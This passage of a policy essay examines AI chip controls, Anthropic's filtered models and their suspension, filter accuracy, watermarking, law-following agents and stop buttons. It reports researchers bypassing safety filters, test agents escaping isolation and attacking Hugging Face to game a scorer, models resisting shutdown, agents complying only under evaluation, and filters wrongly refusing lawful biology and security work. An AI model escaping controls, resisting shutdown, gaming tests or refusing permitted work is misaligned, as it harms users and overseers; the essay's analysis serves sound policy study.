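The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Each call began with a block of data that identified the key, and the receiving chip accepted the block if its 16-bit checksum, a short number used to detect errors, was correct. Because there are only 65,536 possible checksums, a caller could try false blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. Investigators would then be unable to identify the key. Few private customers wanted the chip anyway, partly because they could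 use other encryption, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited Clipper in August 2025 when he argued against kill switches and hidden access in chips. The comparison fits a remote off switch better than a location check, which doesn't let anyone read the owner's data. A thief or a hostile government that obtained the keys to an off switch could use it against every owner at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even required location checks would open new weaknesses, which could also affect allied countries that rely on American chips.

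There is also evidence for the fear that a mild control will grow into a strong one. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper in favour of the idea, suggests that regulators could eventually lock or slow chips in forbidden places, once chips have the necessary mechanisms. The original 2025 bill required a study of ways to check what chips are computing and to alter illegally acquired chips. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Secretary could require "enhanced" mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment, without another vote in Congress. The clause on kill switches would limit that power if it survives. Without that clause, the bill would openly provide a ready-made route to function creep.

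Foreign buyers can react to a new power before it exists. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips allowed any hidden access. Beijing had its own reasons to favour Chinese chips, but the bill gave it an argument for doing so.

### Is an AI chip more like a film or a car?

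The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November the company announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's requirement makes it hard to maintain that location checks are infeasible, though smugglers may be able to defeat a tool meant for cooperative customers.

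*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the main case for building rules into AI chips. Many chips already have some of the necessary parts, such as secure storage for keys and a check that the chip runs only approved firmware. They argue that, with better security, governments could replace broad export bans with conditions on use, which would let lawful foreign customers buy chips they might otherwise be refused. They accept that existing protections would not stop a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory.

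AI chips meet several of the conditions that helped engine immobilisers succeed. A handful of companies design nearly all the chips, and the buyers are mostly data centres with addresses, contracts and a need for technical support. A smuggler who unlocks one chip also can't copy it for everybody, as he could with an unlocked film. He needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, and moving that many leaves traces.

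The attackers are much stronger than film pirates, though. Suppose a government spends $50 million to find a software flaw that defeats the control on a whole model of chip. Spread over 100,000 smuggled chips, that is $500 each, which is small next to a price in the tens of thousands. Even a method that took $5,000 of laboratory work per chip might be worth paying for. Smugglers also have a reason to falsify a chip's location, unlike the courier in Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which compares tracking chips to following a pizza delivery on a phone.

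Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, raised two further problems in a 2024 essay on hardware-enabled mechanisms. A control in new hardware doesn't affect chips already sold, and designers have to keep it secure for as long as people use the chip. Rapid growth would ease the first problem. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and every new chip had the control, three quarters of the stock would have it after two years. But smugglers would want the remaining quarter. Heim therefore treats such mechanisms as a supplement to ordinary enforcement, not a substitute for it.

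Historical comparison can't settle by itself what would follow from building rules into AI chips. In 2024 Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no single model that fits all of AI. One distinction he uses is between technologies that depend on scarce physical materials, which governments can guard, and those that depend on knowledge, which spreads. AI chips resemble nuclear technology in this respect, but the programs that unlock them resemble encryption, so the outcome may depend on whether an attacker has to work on each chip separately.

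On this evidence, the case for location checks is reasonably good as long as a failed check leads to an investigation, and it gets weaker as more of the decision is built into the chip. Much also depends on who runs the servers. A chip company that finds its products in the wrong country may have to report one of its own customers, and Volkswagen showed that a manufacturer can cheat when it controls both the product and the measurement. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that an independent operator, certified by the Commerce Department, run the system. They also want a single body to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

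## What happens when legal limits on AI models are enforced by filters?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Customers use these models over the internet, so Anthropic could cut off anyone within hours, which no exporter can do with a smuggled chip. But Anthropic didn't know which customers were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The general public regained access 19 days later.

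### Why everybody lost access

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with filters that block work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Researchers at Amazon got past those filters and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws that an attacker could exploit. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon alerted officials on the evening of 11 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

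The ban expanded twice between the regulation and its enforcement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But the department's letter covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

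Looking up users' locations would not have been enough, because the letter restricted sending the models abroad and also barred foreign nationals inside the United States from using them. Location alone can't distinguish a French engineer on a work visa in Ohio from her American neighbours. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, an American law firm, points out that the ban would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities, which it avoids doing to protect their privacy. But then hundreds of millions of people would have had to prove their citizenship or residence in case a government someday asked. Identity documents collected for such checks can also be stolen, as happened at Discord's contractor.

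The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A company can check whether a customer is on a list much more easily than it can establish the customer's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

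The two sides never agreed on how serious the danger had been. In *Scoop* (2026), an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

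No court ruled on the order either. A legal-technology company sued to overturn it (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export" therefore remains unsettled. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether it does, because the user never receives the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), considers the government's legal authority plausible but also doubts that remote use is an export.

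### How the filter decides

Fable 5 returned with a retrained filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Such a filter starts as a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describing what to block and what to allow. Engineers then write the filter's training examples to match that document.

The cybersecurity filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. A cheap detector reads the model's internal signals during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. This saves money because the separate model, which costs more to run, examines only a fraction of the traffic.

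Attackers and defenders are hard to tell apart because they ask for the same things. A programmer fixing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it both have to find it first. Anthropic therefore sets the filter to block many requests that it believes are harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually obtain only harmless help. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. German copyright law takes the opposite approach to short extracts, which normally stay online during a dispute. This difference is easier to defend when letting a harmful request through could help someone build a weapon.

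### What the measurements show

Filters for a narrow danger have become much more precise. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's 2025 version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get around it and found no single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

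Both percentages include requests that the filter was right to flag, so neither is an error rate. But very few people ask for help with such weapons, so many of the flagged requests probably come from lawful users, as happens with upload filters.

Cybersecurity is a broader field, and Fable 5's filter stopped most of the dangerous work in it. On a test of writing attacks against the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. Within a few hours, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one.

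Anthropic has published less about how often these filters refuse lawful requests. It acknowledged that the filter it retrained in June flagged more harmless coding work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new biology filter intervened about 85% less often, and the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says programmers will see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the next model. These figures show improvement but not how many people the filters still block, since an 85% cut could be a fall from 10,000 wrong refusals to 1,500 or from 100 to 15.

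A more cautious model can refuse far more of the harmless requests but only slightly more of the dangerous ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. However, screening sequences is itself safety work, so refusing to examine even a toxin could hinder a biosecurity team.

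### Who gets refused, and what can they do?

Security researchers and biologists receive most of the wrong refusals because their lawful work resembles the forbidden work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Mike Famulare, who models the spread of diseases at a Gates Foundation institute, reported that the filter intervened in nearly every session he started, once when he had typed only "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The August retraining unblocked most everyday health and teaching questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, although medicine needs all of them. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure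 drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

When a filter blocks a request, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker Claude model and a notice of the switch. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal that gives a category of reasons, and they can arrange for another model to take over. This is a much milder failure than being denied food rations in Jharkhand, but a fallback model does little for a researcher who needs the strongest model for the work it refuses.

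Anthropic at first hid one of its filters from users. The filter limited help with building advanced AI systems, because Anthropic feared that such help would speed up competitors with weaker safeguards. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Affected users would not have known why their answers were worse, so they could not have objected to the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, the company apologised and made the intervention visible.

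People with a professional need can apply to verification programmes for security and life-science work. Verifying users makes it possible to allow requests that a filter based only on the question would block. But approval takes time, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, only to a set of US organisations. Anyone else can send feedback, though Anthropic's announcements describe no procedure for appealing a single refusal. By contrast, there is a programme for reporting ways past the filters, and the company is setting up a team to watch for the most important reports around the clock.

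### Marking what a machine has made

Anthropic wrote the rules that its filters apply. Legislatures have written a different rule for AI companies to build into their systems. It requires the companies to mark AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it.

| | Hidden mark | Visible label | Duties on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (new systems from August 2026) | Text, images, audio and video | Deepfakes and some text on public affairs | Organisations that publish such material must disclose it |
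| China's labelling measures (September 2025) | A note in the file's data | Content that could mislead the public | Platforms must check files and label suspected AI content |
| California's AI Transparency Act (set for August 2026) | Images, audio and video, but not text | Companies must offer users the option | Large platforms from 2027, camera makers from 2028 |

The European rule requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, which leaves much to engineers' judgment. China lets a user ask for a copy without the visible label if she accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

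In 2025, before the European duty took effect, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. Marks also disappeared after people posted the content. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video containing a standard provenance record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. The publication *Indicator* posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms and found that the platforms labelled about 30% correctly. These tests don't show whether the new laws have improved matters.

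A note attached to a file is easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it, whereas a watermark is a pattern in the content itself. One published method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and makes the model favour one half. In 200 words written by a human, about 100 should come from the favoured halves. The odds of 140 doing so by chance are less than one in ten million.

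Editing weakens this evidence. If rewriting brings the number down to 120, about one human text in 350 would score that high by chance. A university that treated 120 as proof would wrongly accuse about 28 of every 10,000 honest students. Longer texts provide more evidence. In a 2023 study, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect their watermark after people had paraphrased the text, but they needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words.

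In July 2026 Anthropic and 190 others signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which required Anthropic to watermark text from models released after 2 August. At first, only organisations such as regulators, news media and schools could use Anthropic's detector. A school could therefore check a student's essay but the student could not, which would make it hard for her to contest the result.

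### Who approves the next version?

The best argument for filters is that a company can correct them quickly. Anthropic made its secret filter visible within two days, and it replaced the cybersecurity filter in under three weeks and the biology filter in about two months. By contrast, getting a copyright exemption to repair a new kind of machine can take four years, and nobody can retrain a rule fixed in a chip's circuits.

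The alternative to a crude filter may be no public release. Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners because of its hacking ability. It says that waiting for a better biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This estimate is not neutral, because the company earns money from an earlier launch. But most users never ask about virology, and they would have gone without a useful model during the delay for no benefit to themselves.

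Quick retraining also lets a company change the rule itself. The biology filter improved partly because Anthropic rewrote its constitution, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. Cybersecurity interventions fell partly because Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Months earlier, a demonstration that Fable 5 could find vulnerabilities had helped get it withdrawn worldwide. No statute required Anthropic to get outside approval for either change.

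The government influences these decisions, but mostly without published rules. It worked with Anthropic on the June filter, and government testers examined the result. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. An executive order signed earlier in June had expressly avoided a licensing system, yet an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, and Anthropic has also asked for laws that apply equally to all developers.

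Without such standards, it is hard to show that a filter is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) observes that "safety" is defined in practice by whatever the installed classifier flags. A legislature could define the forbidden kinds of help and let companies retrain their filters freely within those limits. Each new version would have to pass two tests, one on dangerous requests and one on lawful requests from people such as security researchers and biologists. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for rating how serious a filter bypass is. Anthropic plans to use it to decide how to respond. The four proposed criteria measure what an attacker gains and how easily, but none counts the lawful requests that a fix would block.

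## Can AI agents be built to obey the law and to stop when ordered?

An AI agent can break the law while carrying out a request that no filter would block. An agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a browser, a bank account or a robot's motors. Asking for cheap concert tickets is lawful, but the agent could get them by breaking into the seller's computer. Developers have two main ways to prevent this. They can write the law as formal rules that a program checks before each action, or have a language model read the law and apply it.

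### A contract for a robot guard dog

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates the first design with an imaginary robot guard dog called Fluffy. Under the contract, Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the house at night, must stay within 200 metres of it, and may use its taser. The Wolfram Language is a programming language suited to symbols and logic, and in it each clause becomes a pair of conditions and a legal result:

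1. Fluffy's sensors turn the scene into facts, such as "night" and "person at 80 metres".
2. The program finds the rules whose conditions match those facts.
3. It returns the results, which can be an obligation, a permission or a violation.
4. Fluffy's control system uses the results to choose an action, and an auditor can later read which rules applied.

Wiles treats everything the contract does not permit as unauthorised, and considers this a safer default for machines that may look for loopholes. This rule suits an agent that only pays invoices, because somebody can list what it needs to do. A robot in a street would need a very long list, and it would still not be allowed to pull a child away from a car if the list left that out.

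Even these three clauses have problems. The first applies to any person, so it would require Fluffy to stop even an owner who comes home late. The contract permits the taser without conditions, but the code permits it only if some condition holds, and the tests set that condition to "true" or "false" by hand. Wiles acknowledges that the program can't resolve conflicting duties and that "stop" could mean warn, block or tackle.

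Wiles also had the January 2024 version of GPT-4 translate four English rules into code. Three of the translations ran normally but applied the wrong rule, and Wiles noticed this only while preparing the paper. One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 km directly above the station counted as zero metres away. Newer models translate better, but someone still has to find the errors that don't stop the program from running.

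Much of the work is defining terms. A formal version of parts of the GDPR contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules about what counts as what, so almost two thirds of it deals with what terms mean. Open texture causes trouble with these meanings, and people who coded the same statute separately had disagreed about them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would list each agent under a person or company accountable for it. While the agent worked, software would check its acts against machine-readable legal instruments, and revoking its authority would serve as a "legal kill switch". To keep the code from becoming outdated, a "legal context clause" would bring in the statutes and judgments in force at the moment of each act.

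AULA's registry would address a gap in present technical protocols, which can show that an agent had permission to use a service but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. The context clause is harder to build, because importing the current law doesn't settle what it means. Blycha and colleagues provide for "semantic evaluation" as well as fixed clauses, so their design would also need something that can interpret meaning. They list drafting and participants outside the system among its limits, and leave practical testing as an open question.

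### An agent that reads the statute

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that much earlier work on coding the law rests on the outdated assumption that computers can't understand ordinary legal language. Current models can read a statute, search for later judgments and apply both to new facts without anyone translating them into code. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents in high-stakes settings to refuse to act illegally, even on their users' orders, and call such agents law-following AI.

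O'Keefe and colleagues' case for building agents to obey the law is strongest for government. Officials may refuse an unlawful order because they fear prison or disgrace, or because they think it wrong, but an agent that only tries to please its user has none of these reasons to refuse. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak substitute for refusal, because legal immunities often protect officials, as in the Michigan unemployment case. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how much the law should require of private agents before release.

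*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that covers more than obeying legal rules. An AI system could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation when its developer's instructions are unclear, and developers could borrow legal concepts to make AI systems more trustworthy. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives the main reasons for choosing law over a company's idea of good values. Elected legislatures make law, anyone can look it up, it is usually more precise than morality, and courts can settle disputes about it.

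This is the best new argument for built-in rules, because it answers Grimmelmann's claim that software can apply only rules. A library agent could learn that a student was ill and extend her loan. An agent advising a bankrupt could apply "undue hardship" as courts do, instead of using a poverty line as a proxy. Models' knowledge of law is no longer the obvious weakness. Lawfare notes that a 2022 model earned no better than a B in law school exams, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

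### Does the ability to interpret cure rigidity?

Using a language model removes one cause of rigidity, since the programmer no longer has to foresee every fact. But a model that can consider an unusual fact may not give it the weight a judge would. In a study cited in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The judges had been more lenient to a sympathetic defendant and had paid little attention to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, even when Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like the judges. Many people would want an agent to behave this way, but it would still lack the mercy missing from older systems.

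Models can also interpret the same legal text inconsistently. Jonathan Choi found that their judgements about a text's meaning changed considerably with the phrasing of the question. A user whose request is refused could therefore rephrase it until the agent complies. Choi and Posner tested older models, so newer ones may do better, but an agency would need to test this before relying on an agent.

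Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a more basic problem in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. An agent that follows the letter of the law will tend to find the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't forbid. Nvidia's engineers did this lawfully when they designed a chip just below the export threshold, and an agent could search for such gaps in thousands of rules at once. If the agent follows the spirit of the law instead, it has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. This argument somewhat overstates the difficulty, because lawyers often agree about a statute's purpose without agreeing about morality. But when they disagree about its purpose, a developer has to choose a method of interpretation for all users.

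If many agents are copies of one model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 officials each have an independent 5% chance of misreading a clause. About 500 will misread it, and the differences between their decisions may alert someone. If 10,000 copies of one model share a single reading with a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is also 500, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Comparing the copies' decisions would not reveal the error, because they would all share it. If someone does notice it, a developer can correct all the copies at once.

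O'Keefe and colleagues worry that the same uniformity could let one district judge change the behaviour of every law-following agent. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from across the country.

### Whose law, and which laws?

An agent may fall under several countries' laws at once. For example, a user in Germany might ask an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, to edit a film clip for viewers in Japan. Kolt and colleagues say the choice of law could depend on where the system, its servers, its developer or its user is located, and add that the location of other people affected also matters. If agents followed the strictest law everywhere, one country's prohibitions would apply in all the others, but following the most lenient would let users choose their law by moving a server.

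Designers of a government's AI agent would have to decide whose interpretation of the law binds it. In Robodebt, the government went ahead with income averaging despite its own lawyers' doubts. An agent bound by the government's interpretation would have raised the debts, while one that relied on its own might have refused. A refusal would have protected hundreds of thousands of people, but allowing it would also let a company's model overrule an elected government until a court decided. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether AI agents in the US government could refuse to follow the president's interpretation.

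One suggestion is that an agent might predict what a court would decide. This ties the agent to a human authority, but courts never rule on many of the rules that bind governments. The prediction would also have to exclude the agent's own power to hide evidence, bribe a judge or obtain a pardon.

Some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", to which developers should add other safeguards. An agent built this way can refuse to do something cruel that the law permits, but it can't refuse without breaking the law when the law commands the cruelty, as the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 did by ordering citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. But they don't settle which laws an agent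 may break, and a developer would have to decide that in advance.

These objections are much weaker for a short list of serious crimes, such as murder and fraud, which most countries forbid in similar terms, than for laws on copyright, speech or tax.

### What has anyone measured?

Tests of whether agents obey the law while carrying out tasks are recent. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that existing benchmarks mainly measured whether agents completed their tasks and did not systematically test whether they respected legal limits. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduced a test for teams of agents, with rules drawn from texts such as the GDPR and tasks in which success conflicts with compliance. The test examines every step, because an agent can reach an acceptable result by breaking the rules.

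The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from an accident that July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The incident shows that capable agents can, for a trivial purpose, do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It doesn't show that law-following AI is impossible, because the agents were in a hacking test and OpenAI had not built them to put the law first.

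An agent may also pass its tests and then behave differently after release. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while being evaluated. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a capable model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants developers to restrict what agents can do and to keep monitoring them after release.

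### Why a stop button may not stop an agent

If an agent misreads the law or ignores it, somebody needs to be able to stop it. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. An agent stopped halfway through a payroll may have paid half the staff, and restarting it could pay those people twice.

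Perez argues that a stop requires an institution as well as a device. Someone must have the authority to order it, a rule must settle what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts, and there must be a way to review the decision. Even a simple button can fail without these. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed a marked stop button that they had the authority to press for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee halted the machine. The man died ten days later.

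An AI agent has no single place for a stop button, because its program usually runs on one company's servers and its model on another's. If the model's provider cuts off the agent's access, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If the user's company blocks one tool, the agent may try another. Even cutting the electricity doesn't undo payments already made or messages already sent, and it may destroy the logs that investigators need.

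The agent might also resist. Suppose a designer gives an agent points for finishing tasks and takes away 1,000 points if it ignores a stop order. The agent will stop if the task is worth 100 points, but it gains by continuing if the task is worth 5,000. Raising the penalty only moves the threshold. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can solve this, so obedience to the stop must rank above every other goal. Language models don't just add up points in this way, but in experiments by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, which Perez also cites, some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions to allow it. The results varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions. A stop that works from outside the agent is therefore safer than one that depends on its cooperation.

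### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, recording what had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez set the categories beforehand, resolved disagreements by fixed rules, and decided some hard cases himself. He then excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

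In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers accounted for the rest. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop had been possible but that either the legal authority or the technology for it was missing.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
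|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Perez's main finding is that, across the whole catalogue, the law was missing more often than the technology. The table shows the opposite for agents. Of the 30 agent cases where the technology was missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about the agents that most companies are now building.

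The 80% figure also needs careful interpretation because the database collects failures, so a stop that prevented harm may never appear in it. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. For example, when a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, and acknowledges that the finding about missing law depends heavily on this choice.

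His survey of the law relies on fewer such judgements. Of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, only seven contain binding duties or powers to stop anything. Only three of those apply to a system in operation: the AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop button, but the Act gives no public authority the power to press it. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but the law may allow them up to 15 days. An agent that acts once a second would take about 1.3 million actions in that time.

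In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would give a public authority such a power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Congress had not passed it by early October. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after certain incidents, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records. Perez notes that the bill doesn't specify the order of the steps or cover the servers, chips and power supply.

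Perez would go further and require companies to maintain a way to stop an agent at each point where someone could intervene. He would also give public authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure and access to the evidence they need. Such powers can also do harm, as the worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed. A hospital or power company that relied on a stopped agent would need to know who could restart it and on what evidence, and none of the 40 instruments fully covers this.
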